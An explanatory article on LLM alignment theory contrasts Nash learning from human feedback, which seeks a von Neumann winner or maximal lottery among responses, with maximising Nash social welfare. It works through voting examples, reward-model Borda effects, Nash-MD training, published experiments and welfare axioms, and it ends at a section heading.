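# Von Neumann winners in Nash learning from human feedback versus Nash social welfare

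## What are the two ideas that carry Nash's name?

Suppose that 51% of people want a language model to answer a certain question with response A, and 49% want response B. Whoever trains the model needs a rule for combining these preferences into a single way of answering. Two such rules are named after the mathematician John Nash. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) selects a way of answering that no other can beat when people compare the responses. Maximising Nash social welfare selects the way of answering with the largest product of the benefits to different people or groups. The two rules give different results in the 51/49 case. NLHF comes from Nash's work on players who compete without any agreement, and Nash social welfare comes from his work on parties who strike a bargain, both published at the start of the 1950s.

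### How a model learns from preferences

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, and a response is the text that comes back. A policy is the model's rule for answering: it gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. To adjust the policy, developers show annotators two responses to one prompt and ask which is better. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, these pairwise comparisons first go into a reward model, a function $r$ that gives every response one score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose response $y$ over response $y'$:

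$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Training then moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training.

For the 51/49 question, this formula puts A ahead of B by ln(0.51/0.49), about 0.04. It gives the same gap whether every annotator is almost indifferent and picks nearly at random, or two camps of almost equal size are each completely certain. Economists would say that these two populations have different utilities, which are numbers for how much a person values an outcome, and that the comparisons don't record how strong the preferences are. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one shared truth. This does little harm when people mostly agree, but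 when they really disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to choosing a voting rule.

### Condorcet winners and cycles

Voting theory has terms for such disagreements, but annotators differ from voters in some ways. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates and voters who can rank all of them, while each annotator sees only a few of an unlimited number of possible responses. It also notes that the annotators may not represent the public. The two definitions that matter most here still apply despite these differences, and an example with three voters is enough to show both.

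| | First case: rankings, best to worst | Second case: rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Voter 2 | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| Voter 3 | C, B, A | C, A, B |

In the first case, B beats both A (with voters 2 and 3) and C (with voters 1 and 2), each by two votes to one. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other response head to head. It wins even though only one voter ranks it first.

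The second case differs only in that voters 2 and 3 have each swapped their two lower choices. Now a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, compares the pattern to rock-paper-scissors. Each voter's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the votes are added up. A reward model cannot reproduce the cycle, because no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this limitation as one of the main reasons for looking beyond reward models, and it is where Nash's first idea becomes relevant.

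### Nash's two results

In 1950 Nash published a two-page note, "Equilibrium points in *n*-person games", and in 1951 a longer paper, "Non-cooperative games". Both concern players who choose their strategies separately and cannot make binding agreements. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

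"The bargaining problem", also from 1950, starts from people who can make binding agreements. Two parties face a range of possible deals and a fallback, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. He derived it from four conditions, which *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) lists in its discussion of the solution:

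- Efficiency: no other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in different units changes nothing.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: striking out deals that would not have been chosen leaves the choice as it was.

The two ideas can give different outcomes in the same situation. Two neighbours each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each gets a utility of 3; if neither does, each gets 1; if only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 4. The only equilibrium is that neither helps, because each neighbour gets 1 more by not helping, whatever the other does. If they can instead sign a contract, with 1 each as the fallback, mutual help gives the largest product of gains, (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, even if contracts can involve tossing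 a coin. The bargaining solution must be efficient but an equilibrium need not be, and here the bargaining solution gives the neighbours 3 each while the equilibrium gives them 1 each.

### From equilibrium to NLHF

The equilibrium ideas later applied to language models predate Nash. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Under the theorem, each player has a strategy, possibly randomised, that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Nash's theorem covers games with any number of players, and their payoffs need not conflict.

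Voting theorists were the first to apply von Neumann's case. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and to Peter Fishburn, who developed it under the name maximal lottery. A lottery here is a probability distribution over the possible responses to one prompt. It is maximal if, on average over the population, people prefer a response drawn from it to one drawn from any other lottery at least half the time. Researchers studying learning from comparisons later arrived at the same concept and called it the von Neumann winner.

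Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF), applied the von Neumann winner to language models at scale. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then looked for the equilibrium of a game with that chance as the payoff. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, made the connection with voting explicit by showing that NLHF and related methods approximate maximal lotteries.

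The payoffs in this game always add up to one, since the second player wins whenever the first loses. Von Neumann's theorem applies to the game because it has two players with strictly opposed interests, and Munos and colleagues cite that theorem to establish the equilibrium. The method is therefore named after Nash even though this case did not need his generalisation. "Von Neumann winner" is the better label for what the method finds, and it would have prevented some confusion.

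The players are two policies. Each produces a response to the same prompt, and the preference model scores the pair. At the equilibrium both players can use the same policy, so one can picture a model playing against a copy of itself. Valko, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a short explainer on his website, describes the result as the policy that no other policy can consistently beat. The annotators have no moves and receive no payoffs. Their comparisons were used earlier to train the preference model, which computes the payoffs. The extra players in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) are also policies, not annotators.

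The equilibrium is therefore not a bargain among the people whose preferences went into it. It could hardly be a bargain between the two policies either. Each wins half the time at equilibrium, and one can win more only if the other wins less, so there are no joint gains to multiply. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that NLHF optimises its lottery over the population as a whole, and that its guarantee about average welfare does not extend to subgroups. A subgroup taking part in a bargain would expect at least some guarantee of that kind.

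### From bargaining to Nash social welfare

Economists also took Nash's product from bargaining and used it to judge outcomes for a whole society. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) credits this step to Nash himself, together with Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, who wrote in 1979. The quantity that the bargaining solution maximises is now called Nash social welfare, as *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) notes. In this use, nobody has to negotiate, because a planner who knows everyone's utilities can calculate the product alone. The fallback becomes a zero point, the outcome that counts as utility zero for each party, and the planner has to decide where to set it.

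A product is attractive because it favours balance. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but for one person from each half the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3, so Nash social welfare favours the first response.

In alignment, the planner is whoever trains the model. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes building Nash welfare, or an egalitarian objective that prioritises the worst-off, into reward modelling. This requires developers to record the preferences of each party (a person or group) separately and give each party a weight. Strictly speaking, nobody bargains here either, but the calculation includes each party's utility separately, which NLHF does not do.

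### A mistake that the names invite

Terminology is little help in telling the two lines of work apart. *GTAlign* (2025) uses the term "game-theoretic alignment", which suggests equilibrium, but its welfare measure is the square root of the user's welfare times the model's, a formula from bargaining theory. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) has RLHF in its title, which could suggest Nash learning from human feedback, but it also uses the Nash bargaining solution.

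One could easily imagine the annotators as parties to a negotiation. *The Homogeneity Problem* (2026), an anonymous blog post, does something close to this when it describes a method it calls Nash DPO. It treats each stakeholder's preferences as a "player" and asks who gets a seat at the table. If Nash DPO belongs to the NLHF family, as the post's talk of a preference game suggests, the post identifies the wrong players, though one post doesn't show that the mistake is common. Who gets a seat is a good question, but it belongs to Nash social welfare, where someone must decide which parties to include.

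In one example in the NLHF paper, Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people in nearly equal numbers, and the equilibrium gives each of three responses a probability of about one third. This split comes from a Condorcet cycle in the types' pooled preferences. It could be mistaken for a fair division among the three types, but the game has no information about which type holds which view.

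The two ideas are connected in some settings. When two people divide something by making offers in turn, the equilibrium approaches the symmetric Nash bargaining solution as both become more patient, a result that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats as the proper link between the two halves of the theory. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which drivers bid tokens for priority lanes, and shows that under certain conditions its equilibrium maximises Nash welfare over the long run. In both cases, unlike in NLHF, the people with something at stake are the players, and the rules of the game lead its equilibrium towards the outcome with the highest Nash product.

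*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods, which is the clearest evidence that they are distinct. It assumes that the developers know which party made each comparison. Where a reward function fits each party's preferences, the paper learns one function per party and maximises a welfare objective, with Nash's product as one option. Where preferences may run in cycles and no reward function fits, it combines the parties' comparisons and computes a von Neumann winner.

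Their opening example shows how the two rules differ. Half the population gives responses A, B and C utilities of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Of the three responses, B has the largest product of utilities, at ¼, while A and C each have a product of zero. In the pooled comparisons, however, every pair ties at 50–50, so no lottery beats any other. Every lottery over A, B and C is therefore a von Neumann winner, including the one that always answers A.

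## What does Nash learning from human feedback look for?

Exact ties between every pair of responses are unusual. In most populations, the comparisons determine a single lottery, and NLHF trains the policy towards it.

### Preferences as payoffs

For a given prompt, $P(y \succ y')$ is the preference model's estimate of the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$. An indifferent person counts as half a vote for each response, so $P(y \succ y') = 1 - P(y' \succ y)$, and a response compared with itself scores ½. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that counting indifference this way requires no extra data if indifferent annotators choose at random, because their choices then split evenly. Developers must, however, shuffle the order in which the two responses appear, since some people tend to pick whichever comes first.

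The same number extends to whole policies. Draw one response from policy $\pi$ and one from policy $\pi'$, and ask how often people prefer the one from $\pi$:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

NLHF looks for the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Voting theorists write the problem with majority margins instead. The margin $M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$ equals $2P(y \succ y') - 1$, so it runs from −1 to +1 and is zero for a tie. Doubling every payoff and subtracting one does not change which policy is best. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use essentially this fact to prove the link between NLHF and maximal lotteries.

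They also give an example in which five people rank three answers to the question "What is your favourite colour?" Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Each cell below gives the margin of the row's colour over the column's.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Green | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Blue | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

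Everyone prefers red to green, and blue beats each of the others by three votes to two.

### Why there is always a solution

No policy can guarantee itself more than ½, because the opponent can always copy it and win half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees exactly ½. Write $p$ and $q$ for the two players' lotteries and $v$ for the best margin that the first player can guarantee. The theorem allows the order of "max" and "min" to be swapped. Exchanging the players turns each margin into its negative, that is, $p^\top M q = -q^\top M p$. Together these give

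$$v = \max_p \min_q\, p^\top M q = \min_q \max_p\, p^\top M q = -\max_q \min_p\, q^\top M p = -v$$

so $v = 0$, and a margin of zero is a preference probability of ½.

If the list of responses is finite, a linear program finds the lottery. It needs probabilities $p(y) \ge 0$ that add up to one and satisfy

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } y'.$$

Checking single responses is enough, because the margin against a lottery is a weighted average of the margins against the responses in it. In the colour example, the condition against blue is $-0.2\,p(\text{red}) - 0.2\,p(\text{green}) \ge 0$. Probabilities can't be negative, so red and green must both have probability zero and blue has probability one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the solution is unique for a generic set of margins, and only special ties produce several. The program needs one variable and one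 constraint for every possible response. That is manageable for three colours but impossible for all the paragraphs a language model could write, so NLHF needs a training algorithm.

### What happens to a Condorcet winner

Blue is a Condorcet winner, and it was no accident that it took all the probability. Suppose $c$ beats every other response, so $M(c,y) > 0$ for all $y \neq c$, and let $p$ be a von Neumann winner. Its margin against $c$ cannot be negative, so

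$$0 \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\,M(y,c) \;=\; -\sum_{y \neq c} p(y)\,M(c,y) \;\le\; 0,$$

which is possible only if $p(y) = 0$ for every $y$ other than $c$.

The proof uses only the sign of each margin. A policy trained to the exact equilibrium therefore gives response A every time in the 51/49 population, just as it would if 99% of people preferred A.

A Condorcet winner may be unlikely among millions of possible texts, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues turn to the Smith set, the smallest set of responses such that each member beats every response outside it. For "Summarize the French Revolution", they imagine a group of good summaries that all beat the rest, even though people disagree about which one is best. A Smith set always exists, and a von Neumann winner never draws a response from outside it. If it did, moving the outside probability onto members of the set could produce a lottery that beats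 the original, but by definition no lottery beats a von Neumann winner.

### Why reward learning picks red

Standard RLHF gives a different answer for the same five people. A reward model has to fit one score per colour to three head-to-head results, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the best-fitting scores satisfy, for every response $y$,

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} \;=\; \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

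The right side adds up $y$'s actual win rates against each of the other responses, and the left side adds up the win rates predicted from the scores. Adding ½ to the left side, for the comparison of $y$ with itself, makes it the same increasing function of $y$'s score for every response. So the responses with higher scores are exactly those with more wins in total.

The total number of wins is the Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the eighteenth century. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Red gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, blue gets 3 × 2 = 6 and green gets 2 × 1 = 2, so red wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the Borda result to RLHF research in 2024.

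Solving the equations for this example gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. Red's unanimous win over green raises its score, and the model uses that same score to compare red with blue, so it overestimates how many people prefer red to blue.

There is a case for red. Nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable compromises. Nash social welfare could favour either colour, depending on how strongly the five people feel. A more serious problem is that the result depends on which comparisons the developers collect. Suppose they draw both colours in each comparison from a pool in which green has share $g$. A colour's Borda score is then its chance of beating a random draw from the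 pool, and blue's score minus red's is $0.1 - 0.5g$. Red wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. With a smaller share of green, the same five people would have produced a reward model that favours blue.

Munos and colleagues prove that, in general, when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit the preferences exactly, the learned reward depends on the distribution of responses that people compared. A preference model avoids this problem in the ideal case, because the share of people who prefer blue to red doesn't depend on how often the two are compared. With limited data, the model still does worse on pairs that annotators rarely saw.

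### Where the idea came from

The voting theorists Kreweras and Fishburn published their work on the maximal lottery in 1965 and 1984, respectively, with Kreweras's publication following seminars held a few years earlier. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in 2015 while working on contextual dueling bandits, problems where an algorithm learns by comparing two options at a time. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, applied the concept to reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses a whole sequence of actions. Munos and colleagues circulated the NLHF paper at the end of 2023.

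Wang and colleagues describe the von Neumann winner as an extension of the Condorcet winner that always exists. They point out in a footnote that an earlier paper seemed to assume a Condorcet winner exists, but that this assumption always holds because the paper's policies can randomise. Some lottery over responses is always unbeaten, even if no single response is.

### The axioms behind it

One argument for maximal lotteries is that they are the only rule with certain attractive properties. The background is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no deterministic way of combining rankings into a collective ranking can meet all three of these conditions: respecting unanimous preferences (Pareto efficiency), comparing two options using only people's preferences between those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives), and having no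 dictator.

In 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt showed that there is a way out if the options include lotteries and the collective preference need not be transitive. As Maura-Rivero and colleagues summarise the result, it makes three main assumptions about how each person compares lotteries:

- Continuity: a small change to either lottery does not reverse a strict preference.
- Convexity: if someone prefers $p$ to $q$, they also prefer any mixture of the two to $q$.
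- Symmetry: $p$ is better than $q$ to the same degree as $q$ is worse than $p$.

With some further technical conditions, exactly one method then satisfies Pareto efficiency, independence and anonymity (equal treatment of every voter). That method ranks the maximal lottery first.

This is a strong result, but I would not use it to settle the choice between the two Nash rules, because Brandl and Brandt's framework already leaves out intensity. In their framework, a person's ranking of the single options determines how that person compares every pair of lotteries. Anyone who thinks strength of feeling should count will reject this before considering the axioms. Independence also covers less than its name suggests, since it applies to the collective comparison of lotteries and not to the probability that each response receives. In a three-way cycle with equal margins, each response has a probability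 of one third, but if one is removed, the winner of the remaining pair has a probability of 1.

In an earlier theorem, published in 2016, Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig showed that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two kinds of consistency. Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Composition-consistency requires that if a set of similar options replaces one option, the set gets the total probability that the single option would have had, and the rule divides that probability within the set as if no other options were available.

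### Copies and near-copies

Composition-consistency matters for language models because a model can word the same answer in hundreds of ways. Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones leave a maximal lottery unchanged, but that approximate clones can change it, however close the approximation.

Suppose, for example, that 50.1% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A gets probability 1. Adding an exact copy of A leaves B at 0, because B loses to both copies. Now suppose we instead add A′, a rewording that 51% of people prefer to A but only 49.9% prefer to B. A beats B, B beats A′ and A′ beats A, with margins of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.02. The only maximal lottery gives A and A′ probability 1/12 each and B 10/12. Adding the rewording has raised B's probability from 0% to about 83%, and this can happen when as few as 0.2% of people rank B between the two wordings.

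The example depends on A and B being nearly tied. If A had beaten B by a clear margin, such a small difference in wording could not have helped B. But close contests are common where people disagree, so developers who use NLHF can't assume that paraphrases are harmless. Near-copies also cause problems for reward learning, because each one added to the comparison pool shifts the Borda scores.

### Adding the KL penalty

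A preference model is most accurate for responses like those in its training data, and a policy that strays far from them may win by exploiting its errors. Munos and colleagues therefore charge each player for moving away from the reference policy $\mu$:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$, which is zero when the two policies are identical, and $\tau$ scales the penalty. The opponent's penalty is added to the first player's payoff, so the game stays symmetric and its value is still ½.

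The penalty makes each player's payoff strictly concave in that player's own policy, and Munos and colleagues use this to prove that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. When people are evenly split on every pair of responses, the payoff $P$ is ½ whatever the players do, so each player just minimises the penalty. The equilibrium is then the reference policy, and the model answers as it did before preference training. The penalty can also keep the policy randomising when there is a Condorcet winner.

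With a penalty, NLHF and RLHF can disagree even when a reward model fits the preferences perfectly. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three responses have rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives every preference exactly. Without a constraint, both methods pick the second response. But suppose the policy must use the first response exactly twice as often as the second, as a very strong penalty would roughly require. RLHF then gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third, because this mixture has the highest expected reward, (ln 9)/3 ≈ 0.73. NLHF always gives the third response, which has a reward of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because people prefer it to a draw from the mixture 50/99 of the time, just over half. The mixture's expected reward is higher because it occasionally gives a very good response, but a preference probability measures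 only how often a response wins.

### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues' algorithm for finding the regularised equilibrium is called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a family of methods that update a probability distribution by multiplying its entries. It starts from some policy $\pi_0$ and repeats three steps, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy: $\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$. The blend is the opponent for this round.
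2. For each response, work out how often people would prefer it to a response drawn from the blend, $P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)$.
3. Increase the probability of responses that do well: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)\big)$.

In the colour example, suppose the policy starts with a third on each colour, with $\eta = 1$ and no penalty, so that the opponent is just the current policy. Red then wins 63% of the time, blue 57% and green 30%. These are the Borda scores in another form, so the first update raises red's share the most. It also lowers the share of green, the only colour that red beats. As before, blue does better than red once green's share is below a fifth, which happens after the third update. Blue's share overtakes red's at the seventh update and then keeps growing.

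Reward learning measures every response against a fixed pool of alternatives, so a response can keep earning credit for beating ones that the trained model would never produce. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the alternatives change along with the policy, so beating bad responses stops counting once the policy no longer produces them.

For the version with a penalty, Munos and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the distance to the equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$, apart from a small error:

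$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2$$

The key step in the proof is that the equilibrium policy scores at least ½ against the blend in the regularised game, so the remaining term cannot increase the bound on the distance. If the learning rate falls over time as $2/(\tau(t+2))$, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This bound applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to store old ones, which would take a lot of memory for a large model.

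The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller. At $\tau = 0.008$, the value in the paper's own experiments, $8/\tau^2$ is 125,000, and the bound after 10,000 rounds is still about 12.5, which is too large to guarantee much. The bound also applies only when the policy is a table with a separate probability for each response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the practical version blends the two policies' predictions for each token and takes one gradient step per round. Munos and colleagues say that blending token by token is not the same as blending whole responses, and they leave the difference for later work.

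### Self-play and its relatives

The related algorithms differ mainly in the opponent.

| Method | Opponent in each round | What theory promises |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | An equal mixture of all past policies | The average of the policies converges |
| Self-play | The current policy | The average converges; the latest policy may circle the equilibrium |
| Nash-MD | A blend of the current and reference policies | The latest policy converges |
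| Best response | The reference policy | It generally does not reach the equilibrium |

Self-play is the simplest method to run. Its guarantee is weak, but Shani and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with a KL penalty, the latest policy of one self-play method also converges. The speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response it can produce, which is tiny for long texts. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on this probability. Calandriello and colleagues developed an online version of Identity Preference Optimization whose update is close to that of the same self-play method.

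Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the explicit opponent with a batch of samples. The current policy produces several responses to one prompt, and each response's reward is its average win rate against the others. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this reward as if it came from a reward model.

Later methods still mostly train a policy against its own output, although *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* extends this to more than two policies. I think the reasons for using NLHF changed more than the methods did in 2025 and 2026. Munos and colleagues had argued that NLHF is more flexible because a preference model, unlike a reward model, can represent cycles. Maura-Rivero and colleagues added the voting axioms as a reason, and Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey adds a welfare guarantee that Gölz and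 colleagues proved.

The guarantee limits distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the policy's average utility, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. It assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between two responses by a Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number $\eta$ (not the learning rate above) sets how closely choices follow utilities. When $\eta$ is large and each annotator contributes one comparison, no rule can keep distortion below about $\eta/2$, and NLHF achieves that figure. Reward learning without a penalty has a distortion of at least about $\eta$ and possibly as much as the order of $\eta^2$. With a KL penalty, NLHF keeps its optimal guarantee if it is compared with policies that stay equally close to the reference.

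So although NLHF ignores preference intensity, it does as well as possible on average utility when intensities are hidden. This is a better argument for NLHF than flexibility, because it applies even if cycles are rare. But $\eta/2$ grows without limit as people's choices become more consistent, and the guarantee covers the average of utilities, not their product.

### An experiment with summaries

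Munos and colleagues tested the approach on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size, about 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. At its peak, the preference model agreed with held-out human ratings about 78% of the time, against 76% for the reward model. They then trained copies of a smaller model that had already learned to summarise from examples, using either RLHF or one of several forms of NLHF, for 10,000 steps each. A setting $\beta$ controlled the opponent, from 0 (the current policy) to 1 (the starting model). PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies.

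| Policy | Win rate against starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play ($\beta = 0$) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Nash-MD ($\beta = 0.125$) | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Nash-MD ($\beta = 0.375$) | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Best response ($\beta = 1$) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points. Nash-MD with $\beta = 0.125$ beat all 13 other policies in the full comparison, which makes it the Condorcet winner among them. RLHF had the highest win rate against the starting model and still lost to Nash-MD head to head, so a win rate against one fixed baseline is a poor guide to which policy is unbeaten. The best-response policy was trained only to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than the others in the table and lost badly to all of them. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned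 to exploit quirks of the preference model.

Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show that NLHF works in practice, not that it is superior to RLHF, since the two approaches relied on different learned models. The 59.8% should therefore not be read as a win for NLHF over RLHF. The penalty strengths also differed (0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for NLHF) and are hard to compare, because one is set against a reward and the other against a probability. No humans judged the final summaries. The experiment also did not separate annotators with conflicting values, so we learn little from it about how NLHF handles the disagreements that motivate it.

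### An experiment with colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues built such disagreements into their populations. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for its favourite colour. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by picking two colours and a person at random and recording which colour that person ranks higher. They trained one copy of the model as a reward model and used it to train a second copy with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard RLHF algorithm. They trained a third copy with SPO. They used no KL penalty for either policy.

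On the five-person population, PPO gave red a probability close to 1 and SPO gave blue a probability close to 1, as the theory predicts. With green removed from the options, PPO switched to blue and SPO stayed with blue. Nobody's preference between red and blue had changed, so the outcome of RLHF depended on whether green was an option, even though everyone ranks green below red.

The comparison was not entirely even. SPO ran for 30 epochs and PPO for 4, with different learning rates. A tenth of each SPO batch was a uniform sample of the colours, so that the model kept trying all three. SPO also had no preference model to learn, because the program looked up the share of people preferring each colour in the dataset. I doubt that any of these differences explains red's win, which follows from the Borda scores. But they mean that the experiment tests only whether training can find the equilibrium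 of a known game with three options, not whether a learned preference model would be accurate enough for open-ended text.

The last population had three people whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle. SPO gave each colour about a third of the probability. PPO put nearly all of it on green, although the three colours have equal Borda scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute such a choice to chance in training, which gives one colour a slightly higher reward that PPO then maximises.

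## What does maximising Nash social welfare look for?

Developers can train a policy with NLHF knowing only which of two responses people prefer, but to maximise Nash social welfare they also need a number for how much each party benefits from each response.

### The objective

Let $u_i(y)$ be the utility that party $i$ gets from response $y$. The party's expected utility from a policy is $U_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,u_i(y)$. Each party has a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to one. The objective is

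$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i \log U_i(\pi)$$

This is the logarithm of the product $\prod_i U_i(\pi)^{w_i}$, so the same policy maximises both. With equal weights, the product is the geometric mean of the utilities.

Because of the logarithm, the effect of a change in a party's utility depends on its percentage size. If two parties have equal weights, raising one's utility from 1 to 1.1 adds as much to the objective as raising the other's from 10 to 11. A policy that leaves any party with a utility of zero has a product of zero, however much the others get.

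When there are many prompts, Zhong and colleagues average each party's utility over the prompts, then multiply the averages. A party can therefore do badly on one prompt and make up for it on another. In NLHF, by contrast, the payoff is an average over prompts, so if the policy can answer each prompt freely, the best lottery for one prompt doesn't depend on how the model answers the rest.

### Between the sum and the worst-off party

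Suppose that two parties have equal weights and the model can give one of two responses. The lopsided response, L, is worth 5 to party 1 and 1 to party 2. The even response, E, is worth 2.5 to each. A whole family of rules, called isoelastic, can compare them:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} U_i^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Here $M$ is the number of parties, and a lower $\alpha$ puts more weight on parties with low utility. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, which utilitarians maximise. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the utility of the worst-off party.

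| Rule | $\alpha$ | L (5, 1) | E (2.5, 2.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian average | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | L |
| Nash (geometric mean) | 0 | 2.24 | 2.5 | E |
| Worst-off party | −∞ | 1 | 2.5 | E |

The choice switches from L to E at an $\alpha$ of about 0.35. Nash and the worst-off rule agree here, but they would disagree about a response worth 10 to party 1 and 2.4 to party 2. Its product is 24, against 6.25 for E, so it ranks higher under Nash. The worst-off rule still ranks E higher, because party 2 would get 2.4 instead of 2.5.

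This family is less arbitrary than it looks. The economist Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a chapter of his book on fair division, derives it from a few conditions on how a planner should rank lists of utilities. The planner must treat all parties alike and must count a gain to anyone as an improvement if nobody loses. Three further conditions then determine the form of the rule:

- Independence of unconcerned agents: a party that gets the same utility from both options has no influence on the choice between them. If the ranking is also continuous, this forces it to take the form $\sum_i g(u_i)$ for some increasing function $g$.
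- Independence of common scale: multiplying everybody's utility by the same positive number changes nothing. Only powers, negative powers and the logarithm satisfy this.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one, so that the gap shrinks and the total stays the same, never reduces welfare. This eliminates powers above 1. A sum of squares, for instance, would rank (6, 0) above (3, 3), by 36 to 18.

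The logarithm corresponds to Nash social welfare. Moulin regards it as a sensible compromise between the utilitarian sum and the egalitarian rule, but these conditions alone don't favour it over similar functions. The case for preferring it depends on what happens when somebody measures utility differently.

### Scales and the zero point

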